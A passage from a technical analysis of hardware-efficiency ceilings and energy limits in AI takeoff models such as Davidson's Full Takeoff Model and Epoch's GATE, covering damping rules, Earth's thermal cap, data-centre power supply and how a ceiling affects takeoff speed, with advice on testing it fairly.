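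The problem could matter more in the FTM. If doubling annual research doubles the speed of progress, an r of 5.2 corresponds to a φ of 0.19 in GATE's notation. Each OOM of hardware efficiency gained then cuts the growth rate by 36% at constant spending, even before r begins to fall. A modeller could avoid the problem in either model by estimating φ and the damping together from the same historical data, instead of estimating φ alone and adding the cap afterwards.

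### What the history of chips suggests

If GATE's rule is right, it should also describe the past, because chips were using up headroom then too. Davidson's estimates of r allow a rough test, having fallen by 39%, from 7.1 in 1970–2008 to 4.3 in 2008–2018. At the growth rates in Davidson's data, chips were about 17 OOMs below GATE's ceiling in 1970. A damping factor that started then would have averaged 0.70 in the first period and 0.38 in the second, a fall of 47%. Davidson's estimates are thus compatible with slowing spread over the whole range, but two averages are not enough to distinguish this from a single drop in the 2000s, which fits equally well. For graphics chips, which are closer to what AI developers buy, r fell only to 5.2.

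Miniaturisation has slowed before reaching its limit. Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026) shows the time between generations of chips getting longer, and notes that the industry's shared roadmap ended ten years ago because it had become too hard. But computing performance did not slow to match, because designers had other ways to improve it. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that speed doubled every 2.3 years across 47 AI chips. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers on tensor cores increased speed by a further factor of ten. Memory bandwidth doubled only about every four years.

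Hardware efficiency therefore has several sources, each with its own limit, and designers turn to a new one as an old one slows. Total efficiency may keep growing at full speed for a long time and then slow sharply when no new source is ready. The specialisation gains in the Direct Approach model work roughly like this, with a separate hard cap at a factor of 250. This history gives some support to a cap that begins to slow growth before the limit is reached, but little to one that has already started to slow chip improvement in proportion to the headroom used since 2025, especially as performance per dollar has recently grown faster than before.

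Uncertainty about where the ceiling lies is another reason to want a smooth curve. Suppose chips face a hard cap that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5 OOMs away. After 17 years, progress would have stopped in two fifths of cases, so growth averaged across all cases would be 16.5%, close to the 18% that GATE's rule gives for that year. But in any single case, chips grow either at 27.5% or not at all, and with a feedback loop those two outcomes lead to very different economies. Sampling a new ceiling for each run, as Epoch did in its transistor model, keeps these cases separate.

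### A new technology under a fixed ceiling

GATE's H max is a limit for CMOS chips and stays fixed throughout a simulation. A successor to CMOS would raise it. Suppose CMOS starts with 3 OOMs of headroom, and a new technology adds 3 more when chips have gained 2. By then the damping factor has fallen to 1/3 and growth to 9% a year. Recalculating the factor with the new ceiling gives 4/6, so growth immediately jumps to 18%.

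The slow growth before the jump is the stranger part of this forecast. Chips took 28 years to gain those 2 OOMs because they were nearing the limit of a technology that was about to be replaced. If the modeller had expected the new technology and set the ceiling at 6 OOMs from the start, the same gain would have taken 20 years. Under a hard cap, the gain takes 17 years in both cases, and the new technology affects the forecast only if it arrives too late to prevent growth from stopping.

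Neither treatment includes the cost of inventing the successor. Davidson argues that the relevant research over short periods is AI chip design, while entirely new kinds of computing draw on broader fields such as materials science. Annual spending in those fields is already larger, so it has less room to grow. Davidson therefore thinks the FTM may underestimate progress in the short term and overestimate it in the long term. But Davidson also thinks a new technology might improve faster than the current one. A modeller could account for successors by giving each technology its own ceiling and start date, but this would require several more guesses.

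### Restarting the model later

GATE's damping factor starts at 1 whatever the simulation's start date, because it measures headroom relative to the starting value of H. In the default model, growth has slowed to 16.5% by the time chips have gained 2 OOMs. If a user starts a new simulation from that point with the same ceiling and the default growth rate, growth returns to 27.5%, although the chips are the same.

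The two runs agree only if the user also lowers the initial growth rate to 16.5%, because the equation depends on the ratio of initial growth to headroom, and 27.5 / 5 equals 16.5 / 3. Users would enter the growth rate they observe, so forecasts made at different dates are consistent only if real chips have followed GATE's curve in the meantime, and so far they haven't. A version of GATE started in 2006, with growth of 28% and the same ceiling, would have had 7.3 OOMs of headroom and would have forecast growth of about 20% for 2025, whereas Epoch's default for that year is 27.5%.

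Recent price data make the difference larger. By the end of 2025, chips had used up about 0.45 of the 5 OOMs. In the default simulation, gaining 2 more OOMs from there takes another 24 years. Restarting the simulation at the new level resets the factor to 1, which shortens this to 22 years. Replacing the default growth rate with the observed 49% a year shortens it to 15 years.

A factor that depends only on the distance still to go would avoid the problem. For example, growth could continue at full speed until chips are 2 OOMs from the ceiling and then fall in proportion to what remains:

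Λ = (log10 H max − log10 H) / 2, or 1 if that is smaller

At GATE's growth rate, gaining 2 OOMs then takes 17 years instead of 21 if the ceiling is at 5 OOMs, and 20 years instead of 28 if it is at 3. The starting date no longer affects the factor, and growth slows late enough to fit the recent history of graphics chips. The choice of 2 OOMs is a guess, so a modeller who adopts this rule should also try 1 and 4.

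## Limiting total computation by energy and heat

A ceiling on hardware efficiency leaves spending on chips unlimited. At GATE's default ceiling of 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, with 30% of chips wearing out annually, an economy that spends $1 trillion a year on chips eventually has a stock that performs 3.3 × 10^35 FLOP per year. If it spends $100 trillion, it has a hundred times as much. GATE's second bound, the thermal cap C_L, limits the world's total FLOP per year however rich the economy becomes. (The formulas and default values below are Epoch's, but most of the worked examples are not.)

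### The thermal cap

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. Epoch estimates how much Earth radiates from the Stefan-Boltzmann law for a perfectly black body:

P = σ × A × T^4

Here P is the power radiated, σ a physical constant, A the surface area and T the absolute temperature. For a sphere of Earth's size at 300 kelvin, *GATE* gives roughly 5 × 10^24 joules a year. Epoch assumes that computing can use 1% of this and multiplies by the CMOS limit:

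5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule × 5 × 10^22 joules per year = 2.5 × 10^38 FLOP per year

The default value of C_L is 2 × 10^38. A footnote elsewhere in the paper gets that number by using 4 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. The energy figure is also approximate, since the stated inputs give 7.4 × 10^24 joules, while the sunlight Earth absorbs and re-radiates comes to about 3.9 × 10^24. These discrepancies are small. Numerical precision has a larger effect, because the default counts 4-bit operations, and at 16 bits the cap would be 1.5 × 10^37.

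Epoch doesn't explain why it chose 1%. That is about 100 times the energy the world now uses, or an average of 3.1 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has a warming effect of nearly 4 watts per square metre, so computing at the cap could warm the planet by more than 2°C if the energy came from fuels, nuclear reactors or solar stations in space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight. They are limited by land instead, since panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover more than a quarter of the world's land to supply 5 × 10^22 joules a year.

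Epoch's low case combines present world energy use, 5 × 10^20 joules a year, with an efficiency two standard deviations below the CMOS estimate:

5 × 10^20 × 1.6 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^34 FLOP per year

Even this assumes that computing gets all the energy people now use for everything. The high case, which is useful only as an outer bound, uses all the energy that Earth radiates and an efficiency two standard deviations above the estimate, which gives 5 × 10^41. If that energy came from anything but sunlight already reaching Earth, the planet would have to radiate twice as much heat. By Epoch's formula, its temperature would rise from 300 kelvin to 357 kelvin (84°C).

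The default cap is far above what GATE requires for full automation. Training AI that can do every task takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP by default, and a world computing at the cap could perform that many in six days, even with today's algorithms. Running an AI worker on the hardest tasks takes about 10^24 FLOP a year, so the default cap allows 200 trillion AI workers and the low case allows 80 billion, compared with 3.6 billion human workers. The thermal cap therefore mostly limits how large the economy can grow after AI has automated everything.

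### How usable computation levels off

GATE lets people buy more chips than the cap allows but reduces how much of the stock they can use:

usable compute = Q / (Q / C_L + 1)

Q is the number of FLOP per year that all existing chips could perform. Only part of Q can be used to train and run AI.

| Stock Q, as a multiple of C_L | Share of the stock that is usable | Usable compute, as a multiple of C_L | Usable compute gained per extra unit of stock |
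|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.91 | 0.008 |

The formula has no noticeable effect until the stock is within about a factor of ten of the cap, whereas GATE's damping factor for hardware efficiency slows growth from the first year.

The formula is mathematically convenient but doesn't describe how a heat limit would work. When Q equals C_L, the planet could by definition just tolerate every chip running, yet in GATE half of them contribute nothing. A hard cap would let all of them run and then allow no more. But the two versions never differ by more than a factor of two, or 0.3 OOMs, while Epoch's range for C_L spans almost 7 OOMs, so a modeller can ignore the cap's shape and focus on its value.

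### Why the two bounds should move together

At the maximum hardware efficiency, enough chips to equal the thermal cap would cost

2 × 10^38 ÷ 10^23 = $2 × 10^15

or $2 quadrillion. World output at the start of a GATE simulation is $110 trillion a year, so this is about 18 years of it. Replacing the 30% of chips that wear out would cost another $600 trillion annually. If the world devoted a tenth of its output to replacements, output would have to be 55 times its starting level, which takes 15 years at 30% growth. With a hardware ceiling of 10^21, the same stock would cost 100 times as much.

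The efficiency of chips has no influence on the $2 quadrillion, because both bounds are proportional to FLOP per joule. Before rounding, Epoch's inputs give

(5 × 10^15 × 5 × 10^22) ÷ (5 × 10^15 × 3.6 × 10^8 ÷ 10) = $1.4 × 10^15

The two factors of 5 × 10^15 cancel, leaving the price of ten years of electricity at $0.01 per kilowatt-hour, because Epoch's hardware ceiling includes only the cost of electricity.

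GATE nevertheless lets users set the two bounds separately, so they can assume extremely efficient chips for one bound and inefficient ones for the other. With the highest hardware ceiling, 10^25, and the lowest thermal cap, $8 billion of chips would reach the cap. With the lowest ceiling, 10^21, and the highest cap, reaching it would take $500 quintillion of chips. A modeller who draws inputs at random should draw FLOP per joule once, at one numerical precision, and calculate both bounds from it. The energy available for computing, the price of electricity and the life of a chip can then vary separately.

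The same applies to a successor to CMOS. At Forethought's Landauer figure of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, 5 × 10^22 joules would power 1.5 × 10^42 FLOP a year, three times the top of GATE's range. Raising the hardware ceiling to represent such a technology while leaving C_L at its default would understate how much computation the planet could support by nearly 4 orders of magnitude.

GATE also keeps C_L constant throughout a simulation, although today's chips are far from the CMOS limit. With the same energy, H100s would perform only 7 × 10^34 FLOP a year, almost 3,000 times less than the cap. This simplification matters little in GATE because that many H100s would cost more than 600 times world output, but it would be a serious error in a model with a tighter energy limit.

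### Forethought's estimate of chip production

Forethought asked how far AI and robots could expand chip production before energy ran out. AI now uses 0.1% to 0.3% of electricity, and that share could rise a hundredfold. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could also increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000 times. Together these allow a 300,000-fold expansion, which Forethought rounds down to 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Capturing all the sun's output with panels in space would add another 9 OOMs.

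Forethought doesn't convert this into joules, but the conversion is simple. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours. A terawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10^15 joules, so the AI share was between 1 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^17 joules, and 300,000 times that is 3 × 10^22 to 9 × 10^22. GATE's allowance of 5 × 10^22 is in the middle of this range. The agreement is partly luck, since Epoch assumed its 1%, but modellers can treat the two as the same energy limit.

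Both figures are generous. Forethought's multiplication implies a 3,000-fold increase in total electricity generation. Producing that much with 20%-efficient solar panels would require covering about half of Earth's surface, including oceans. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and sets aside human constraints such as regulation. GATE's cap does not apply to Forethought's 9 additional OOMs in space, because chips there can radiate heat without warming Earth.

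### Power supply and grid connections

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and, in its central projection, will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's newer *World Energy Outlook* projects about 1,000 TWh for 2030, according to the summary in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). That is 3.6 × 10^18 joules, so GATE's energy allowance would still be 14,000 times larger.

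Total supply grows slowly by comparison. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast of 3.6% growth a year, or roughly 1,100 TWh. At that rate, the world's entire electricity supply would take about 175 years to reach 5 × 10^22 joules.

Data centre developers already have trouble getting power. Some in America plan to burn gas on site because grid connections take so long. But gas turbines are scarce, and the IEA calculates that these developers would need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their data centres demand. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, will probably be in short supply until at least the end of 2027. The IEA concludes that these bottlenecks make faster near-term growth less likely, despite booming investment.

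Planned data centres would need far more power than grids can supply. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the *World Energy Outlook*, gives the same total for fewer than 100 large AI projects. Drawing 50 gigawatts all year would use 438 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

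### Whether a takeoff model should include the nearer limits

For a takeoff lasting a few years, the energy available in those years matters more than the amount the planet could eventually tolerate. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, or a factor of 5.4 over five years. Together these allow about 16 times as much AI computation in 2030 as in 2025, which is growth of about 75% a year.

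The power needed to train frontier models has grown faster than that, doubling every year according to Epoch. Five more doublings would multiply it by 32, so the largest run's share of all AI power would have to rise about elevenfold. A developer can increase its largest run's share for a while by concentrating its chips on one project, and the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months. Eventually, the largest run can grow only as fast as total AI power.

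Epoch's GATE model includes an adjustment cost for rapid expansion, which captures some of the difficulty of increasing the power supply quickly. But Epoch based that cost on chip factories, not power plants or transmission lines, and a planner in the model can always expand faster by paying more. GATE therefore probably overestimates how quickly computation could grow in the next few years.

A permanent cap at today's power supply would be worse than none. Shortages encourage companies to build turbines, transformers and power plants, and the IEA sees a possible upside in demand after 2030 as that investment pays off. AI and robots might also speed up construction. Power is better modelled as a limit that rises over time:

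C_L in year t = FLOP per joule in year t × joules available to AI in year t

The B200 performs 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits. If this is the level for 2025 and efficiency improves by 40% a year, it will reach 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP per joule in 2030. If AI chips got all of the projected 950 TWh, they could perform about 4 × 10^31 FLOP that year. This is nearly 7 OOMs below GATE's default cap and 3 OOMs below the lowest value that GATE accepts, so users cannot represent present power limits by lowering C_L and would have to change the code.

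Even with cheaper or more plentiful energy, time would still limit a single training run, because some steps have to follow one another and each takes a minimum time however many chips a developer owns. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that on modern GPU systems these delays would start to cap runs at around 3 × 10^30 FLOP. With GATE's maximum software efficiency of 10^4, such a run would provide 3 × 10^34 effective FLOP, a hundredth of what full automation requires. In GATE, AI can also make up for less training by computing longer on each task. By default, this adds up to 2.5 OOMs, which would be just enough to close the gap. A model that includes this limit should apply it to the largest training run, not to total computation, since the same delays don't stop anyone from running more copies of a finished system.

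The main uncertainty in the rising energy limit is how fast AI's power supply can grow after 2030. If it grows from 950 TWh in 2030 by 15% a year, it would reach GATE's 5 × 10^22 joules around 2100, or in the mid-2050s if it grows by 50% a year.

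## Testing how much the ceiling changes takeoff speed

The most direct way to test a ceiling's effect is to run the same model with several ceilings and compare the results. No published runs of the FTM or GATE appear to vary only the hardware efficiency ceiling, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from Davidson's general tests of the FTM's inputs and from calculations based on published growth rates. Both suggest that the ceiling has little effect on takeoff speed as long as hardware efficiency is still a few OOMs below it when takeoff begins.

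### Davidson's sensitivity tests

With every input at its best-guess value, the FTM produces a takeoff of about 5 years. Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with random inputs, each equally likely to fall above or below its best guess. The median takeoff in those runs lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5.

The median is shorter than the best guess for two reasons. First, Davidson rejected draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research on software and chips. This ruled out many cases with a wide effective FLOP gap and AGI that is easy to train, and it lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. Second, some draws made research easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

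To rank the inputs, Davidson moved each one from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. Seven inputs mattered most for takeoff speed, in this order:

1. the effective compute needed to train AGI
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much progress suffers when more researchers work in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier it is to automate research than other work
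6. how strongly the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer

The hardware ceiling is not on the list, and it is unconfirmed whether Davidson varied it. If he did, its effect was smaller than those of these seven over the range he used. If he left it fixed, the ranking is no evidence about the ceiling.

The returns to hardware research are not on the list either, although software returns come fourth. The FTM's cap lowers hardware returns as chips approach the limit, so if those returns matter little, the ceiling probably matters little too. This is weak evidence, because a low ceiling can push the returns to zero, well below any plausible present value.

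Changing one input at a time also misses how inputs interact. A low ceiling may slow takeoff only a little when software improves quickly but a lot when it doesn't, and a test that holds software progress at its best-guess value covers only the first case. Epoch AI itself calls the analysis "a superficial sensitivity analysis".

### A bounding sum

A simple sum shows how much a ceiling could matter. (The calculations from here on are not Davidson's or Epoch's, unless the text says so.) Without any help from AI, Davidson expects spending on computation to grow at 22% a year and software efficiency at 31%, while FLOP per dollar at first doubles every three years, which is 23% a year. The rates add up to 76%, so a gap of 4 OOMs takes

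ln(10^4) / 0.76 = 12.1 years

If chips never improved at all, the total would be 53%, and the crossing would take

ln(10^4) / 0.53 = 17.4 years

At these rates, a ceiling can add at most about five years to takeoff, and only if chips have already reached it when takeoff begins. Chips improve by only 1.2 OOMs in 12.1 years, so a hard cap further away than that has no effect.

A crude way to include AI is to assume that it makes software and hardware research three times as fast throughout takeoff. The total growth rate is then 184%, and the crossing takes 5.0 years, the same as Davidson's best guess. Chips improve by 1.5 OOMs in that time. With no hardware progress, the crossing would take 8.0 years.

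The table gives the length of takeoff in years for both cases, under a hard cap and under GATE's damping factor.

| Headroom when takeoff begins | No help from AI, hard cap | No help from AI, GATE's rule | Research three times as fast, hard cap | Research three times as fast, GATE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 12.1 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 OOMs | 12.1 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 3 OOMs | 12.1 | 12.8 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
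| 2 OOMs | 12.1 | 13.2 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 1 OOM | 13.0 | 14.1 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| None | 17.4 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Lowering the headroom from 5 OOMs to 3 lengthens takeoff by less than four months in every column. The same change affects forecasts of hardware efficiency far more, delaying a gain of 2 OOMs by several years under GATE's rule. Takeoff is less sensitive because hardware supplies only about a third of the growth in effective compute, and takeoff ends before chips have improved much.

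The sum also leaves out a one-time source of growth. Early in takeoff, developers can use a larger share of the world's chips for the largest training run. If this covers 1 of the 4 OOMs, the times without help from AI fall to 9.1 years with hardware progress and 13.0 years without it, and the ratio between them stays the same.

### The feedback that the sum leaves out

In the FTM, AI speeds up research only a little at first and then much more, so a constant factor of three describes the effect poorly. Davidson reports that the median doubling time for FLOP per dollar across the simulations is 3.1 years at ten years before full automation. This falls to 2.7 years at five years before, 1.2 years at two years before and 0.3 years at one year before. The doubling time for software falls from 2.9 years to 0.2 over the same period.

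These figures give a rough idea of how much headroom a three-year takeoff uses. Interpolating between them, chips gain about 0.8 OOMs in the first two years. They gain another 1 OOM in the last year if the doubling time stays at 0.3 years, or about 2 OOMs if it keeps falling at the same pace. The total is between 1.8 and 3 OOMs, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 in the bounding sum. (The medians at different dates come from different simulations, and the FTM's own ceiling may already have slowed some of them.)

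A ceiling with 2 OOMs of headroom could therefore stop hardware progress in the final year of a fast takeoff. But one year before full automation, software adds 1.5 OOMs a year to effective compute, while hardware adds about 1.0. World output is doubling every 0.7 years, so spending adds about 0.4 if it grows in line with output. Without hardware progress, growth in effective compute falls from 2.9 OOMs a year to 1.9, and the last year of takeoff takes a year and a half instead.

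The half year is probably an underestimate, because losing hardware progress also weakens the feedback loop. This effect is limited because the FTM ties automation to the size of the largest training run. Slower chips delay each stage of takeoff, but they don't change the share of research AI can do once that run reaches a given size.

Two other effects lengthen takeoff further. The first is that less computation means fewer copies of each AI working on research and fewer experiments. The second is that software has to contribute more if hardware contributes nothing. Software supplies 2.0 of the 4 OOMs in the five-year example, but 3.2 in the eight-year version without hardware progress. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative software research produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so the extra 1.2 OOMs require about nine times as much cumulative research. The 1.5 OOMs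 from hardware require only about twice as much cumulative hardware research. A ceiling thus removes the gains that take the smallest increase in research, so 8.0 years is too short an estimate if chips have stopped improving.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also compares several scenarios with and without AI automation, and the strength of the feedback varies between them. Automation shortens takeoff from 14.0 years (about 12 in the summary) to 5.0 in the medium best-guess scenario, from 63.6 to 15.7 in a scenario where AGI takes longer to develop, and from 46.5 to 27.0 in a conservative version of the medium scenario. None of these runs turns off only hardware progress, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from better chips. A run that did so would be the most informative one to add, because it would put an upper limit on the effect of any ceiling.

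### When the ceiling matters more

A ceiling is more likely to matter if AGI is hard to train. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 2 to 3 OOMs if training AGI takes 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but 5 to 6 OOMs if it takes 10^38 or more. At the growth rates in the bounding sum, crossing 6 OOMs uses between 1.8 and 2.3 OOMs of hardware headroom. Takeoff also begins later when AGI is harder to train, so chips will have less headroom left by then.

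The headroom left when takeoff starts may be small. By the end of 2025, chips had used about 0.45 OOMs of the headroom above an H100. If performance per dollar continues to rise by 49% a year, they will have used 1.1 OOMs by the start of 2030 and 2.0 by the start of 2035. With 3 OOMs of headroom above the H100, the central value from the earlier recalculation, 1.9 would remain in 2030 and 1.0 in 2035. With 2.3 OOMs, the estimate for CMOS chips that stay as expensive per watt as they are now, only 0.3 would remain in 2035. A takeoff starting then would take almost as long as it would with no hardware progress, unless a new technology raised the ceiling. Ho and colleagues make the related point that if chips are close to fundamental limits, the returns to further research on CMOS may soon fall rapidly.

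Weak software progress has a similar effect. GATE's default requirement for full automation is 10^36.5 effective FLOP. With the largest software improvement the model allows, 10,000-fold, a developer would need 3.2 × 10^32 physical FLOP to reach it. The table shows the cost of enough chips to do this in a year at full speed, and the cost if software improved only a hundredfold.

| Hardware efficiency (FLOP per year per dollar) | Software improves by 10^4 | Software improves by 10^2 |
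|---|---|---|
| 10^18, as for the H100 | $320 trillion | $32 quadrillion |
| 10^21, GATE's lowest ceiling | $320 billion | $32 trillion |
| 10^23, GATE's default ceiling | $3.2 billion | $320 billion |

With excellent software, the first 3 OOMs of hardware progress cut the project's cost from three times world output, which is impossible to pay, to an amount large technology companies could pay. Another 2 OOMs make it cheaper but have little effect on whether it happens. With weaker software, the higher ceiling determines whether it happens, because the project would otherwise cost $32 trillion, or 29% of world output at the start of a GATE simulation. GATE's option of letting AI compute longer on each task could cut all these costs by up to a factor of about 300. A test of the ceiling that keeps software at its default may therefore miss most of the ceiling's effect.

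### After full automation

Davidson's measure of takeoff speed stops when AI can do all cognitive tasks, but hardware can keep improving after that. Davidson gives a condition for whether AI researchers could make hardware progress accelerate on its own, with software and spending held constant:

r × (1 − α) > 1

As before, r is the return to hardware research, and α is the share of research tasks that require equipment instead of thought. Davidson's values, about 5 for r and 0.3 for α, easily satisfy the condition.

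A ceiling eventually reverses this by lowering r. If r starts at 5.2 and falls in proportion to the remaining headroom, and if AI researchers can use better chips immediately, then with 5 OOMs of initial headroom, growth in FLOP per dollar accelerates until chips have gained 3.0 OOMs. The turning point comes after 1.6 OOMs if the initial headroom is 3 OOMs, and after 0.8 if it is 2. If chips have already gained 2 OOMs before full automation, growth in FLOP per dollar would still be accelerating when full automation begins with 5 OOMs of initial headroom, but would already be slowing with 3.

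The ceiling also determines how cheap AI labour can become. With today's algorithms, an AI worker doing GATE's hardest tasks needs 10^24 FLOP a year, which takes $1 million worth of H100s. The same compute would take $1,000 worth of chips at a ceiling of 10^21, and $10 worth at 10^23. Two ceilings can therefore give nearly the same date for full automation but very different numbers of AI workers a few years later.

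A hundred times as many AI workers wouldn't produce a hundred times as much output. Davidson guesses that unlimited AGI would raise world output only about sixfold if machinery and other physical capital stayed the same. A higher ceiling on hardware efficiency becomes more valuable as factories and robots multiply, which probably takes longer than training AGI.

### Why better chips take time to matter

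In GATE, better hardware improves only newly bought chips, while better software improves the whole stock of chips. A ceiling on hardware efficiency therefore takes time to have an effect, as a better chip does.

Suppose that annual spending on chips is constant, that 30% of chips wear out each year, and that hardware efficiency has been growing at 27.5% a year. Many of the chips in use are then less efficient than new ones. If new chips stop improving, owners still replace their old chips with better ones, so the total capacity of the stock keeps rising until it is 1.9 times what it was when progress stopped.

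The next table shows how much effective compute the world loses, compared with uninterrupted progress, when either chips or software stop improving. The comparison assumes that software had also been growing at 27.5% a year.

| Years after progress stops | Loss if new chips stop improving | Loss if software stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 24% |
| 2 | 18% | 42% |
| 3 | 32% | 56% |

If spending on chips grows by 50% a year, the stock of chips is newer on average, and the first-year loss from hardware rises to 10%, still less than half the loss from software. A hard cap reached in the last year of takeoff would therefore have little effect on the date of full automation in GATE. The bounding sum overstates the ceiling's effect in this respect, because it applies FLOP per dollar immediately to all the computation in the largest training run.

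The delay can be longer than this calculation suggests because manufacturers may need new equipment before they can make a new design. The FTM has an optional lag between designing chips and starting to produce them, and it tracks the stock of chips separately from annual production. GATE, which came two years later, makes a similar distinction between new and existing hardware but connects it more closely to investment decisions. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praised the distinction as realistic and believed it was new to GATE.

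### What GATE's reviewers said about its limits

Epoch lets anyone change GATE's ceiling in the online version of the model, but no comparisons have been published, so there are no results to compare with the calculations above. Golub came closest to asking for such a comparison in a review. Golub welcomed GATE's use of physical limits, which many technology leaders ignore, and suggested that Epoch also try treating its growth trends as "logistic curves masquerading as exponential" to see how the conclusions would change. For hardware, this would mean replacing GATE's damping factor with a cap that acts late. Golub did not object to the ceiling's value.

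Greenblatt was more critical, but of other parts of the model. Greenblatt asked, among other things, whether AI could change how fast companies build chip factories, either by automating construction or by inventing a way around the existing supply chain, and considered GATE's assumptions here "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or more capable than people. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff Greenblatt considered most likely.

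If that criticism is right, GATE is a poor tool for measuring how the ceiling affects a fast takeoff. Extra research spending hardly speeds up chip progress in GATE, so a test would mostly show how the damping factor slows ordinary progress. In the FTM, AI can use up several OOMs of headroom in a couple of years, so a small effect in GATE wouldn't imply a small effect in the FTM.

### Models that hold hardware fixed

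Some newer work on takeoff does not model hardware progress. In its 2025 research on a software intelligence explosion, Forethought examines whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed amount of computing power. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, mainly models how AI speeds up software research and takes the growth of computing power from a separate forecast. Neither approach includes H max, so a hardware limit can affect the results only through the amount of computing power the modeller assumes.

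An appendix to Davidson's 2023 report already contained a calculation of this kind. Davidson supposed that AGI does all software research on a fixed set of chips, and thought it about 65% likely that each doubling of its output would come faster than the last. If that happened, the median guess was that software would improve by another 2 to 3 orders of magnitude before progress slowed. This is a large part of why Davidson expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year.

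Holding hardware fixed is reasonable over such a short period. New chips take time to manufacture, and the calculation for GATE suggests that a year without better chips reduces effective compute by only 6% to 10%. Holding hardware fixed also makes the argument more robust, because if software alone can produce an explosion, one could happen even if chips are near their limits.

Holding hardware fixed becomes less accurate as takeoff gets longer. In the five-year example, removing hardware progress adds at least three years. Fixed computing power could also hold back software research, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. Davidson lists this as one reason the explosion might not happen. A modeller who holds hardware fixed should therefore check afterwards that takeoff in the model was short enough to justify this.

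### How to run a fair test

A fair test has to vary only the headroom, so the starting efficiency and the ceiling should use the same numerical precision. For example, the 16-bit speed of an H100 should be paired with a 16-bit ceiling, or the 4-bit speed of a B200 with a 4-bit ceiling. The modeller can then run the model with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 OOMs of headroom, and once with no ceiling. GATE's permitted values leave at least 2 OOMs, so the 1-OOM run requires changing the code.

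Each ceiling needs a run with a hard cap, one with GATE's damping factor and one with a cap that acts late, because how a ceiling takes effect can matter as much as its value. In the five-year example, replacing a hard cap at 3 OOMs with GATE's damping factor adds half a year, while lowering the ceiling from 5 OOMs to 3 with the damping factor in place adds less than three months. Testing five ceilings under three rules takes 15 runs, plus the one without a ceiling.

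Every run should start at the observed growth rate of hardware efficiency. GATE's rule ensures this because its damping factor always starts at 1, but other rules may not. For example, a cap that begins to act 2 OOMs below the ceiling would immediately halve growth in the run with 1 OOM of headroom. The modeller then has to raise the constant θ in GATE's research law, or the starting value of r in the FTM, until the model matches the observed rate again. Otherwise the test partly measures the effect of a wrong starting growth rate.

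The other inputs should vary too, particularly software returns and the compute needed to train AGI. The best method is to draw a set of inputs at random, run the model on that set with every ceiling, and record the differences in takeoff speed. In Davidson's Monte Carlo, takeoff lasts 0.8 years at the 10th percentile and 12.5 years at the 90th, so comparing the medians of separate batches of runs could easily hide a difference of a few months between ceilings.

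All runs need to use the same version of the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years in a development copy of the FTM's website, compared with 2.9 years in Davidson's report. This 0.7-year difference is as large as the effect of a ceiling with 2 OOMs of headroom in the five-year example.

The results should include the dates at which AI can automate 20% and 100% of tasks, and the time between them. A ceiling that delayed both dates by three years would not change takeoff speed, but it would matter to anyone planning for AI. A separate measure should cover the period after full automation, such as the number of AI workers the world can run five years later. One of Davidson's alternative measures ends when the world can run 10 billion AGIs, but this threshold is too low to cover that period, because with best-guess inputs the world could already run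 about 10 trillion by the time somebody trained the first one.

Each case in GATE should also be run from several initial guesses, because the results depend on a numerical search for the planner's best investment path, and that search can go wrong. Greenblatt tried one combination of settings for which the simulation never finished. If changing the ceiling moves the results less than changing the initial guess does, the difference can't be attributed to the ceiling. Golub found the curves on the GATE website too jagged and recommended smoothing them for readers, but a modeller testing the ceiling should use the unsmoothed output, because jagged curves may be a sign of numerical error.

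Modellers can also catch errors by checking the planner's objective. With all other inputs equal, a higher ceiling lets the same research spending produce chips that are at least as good, and the planner can always leave surplus computation unused. The best achievable value of household consumption over time therefore can't fall when the ceiling rises. If it falls in GATE's results, the search has failed in at least one of the two runs, and the modeller should discard the comparison.
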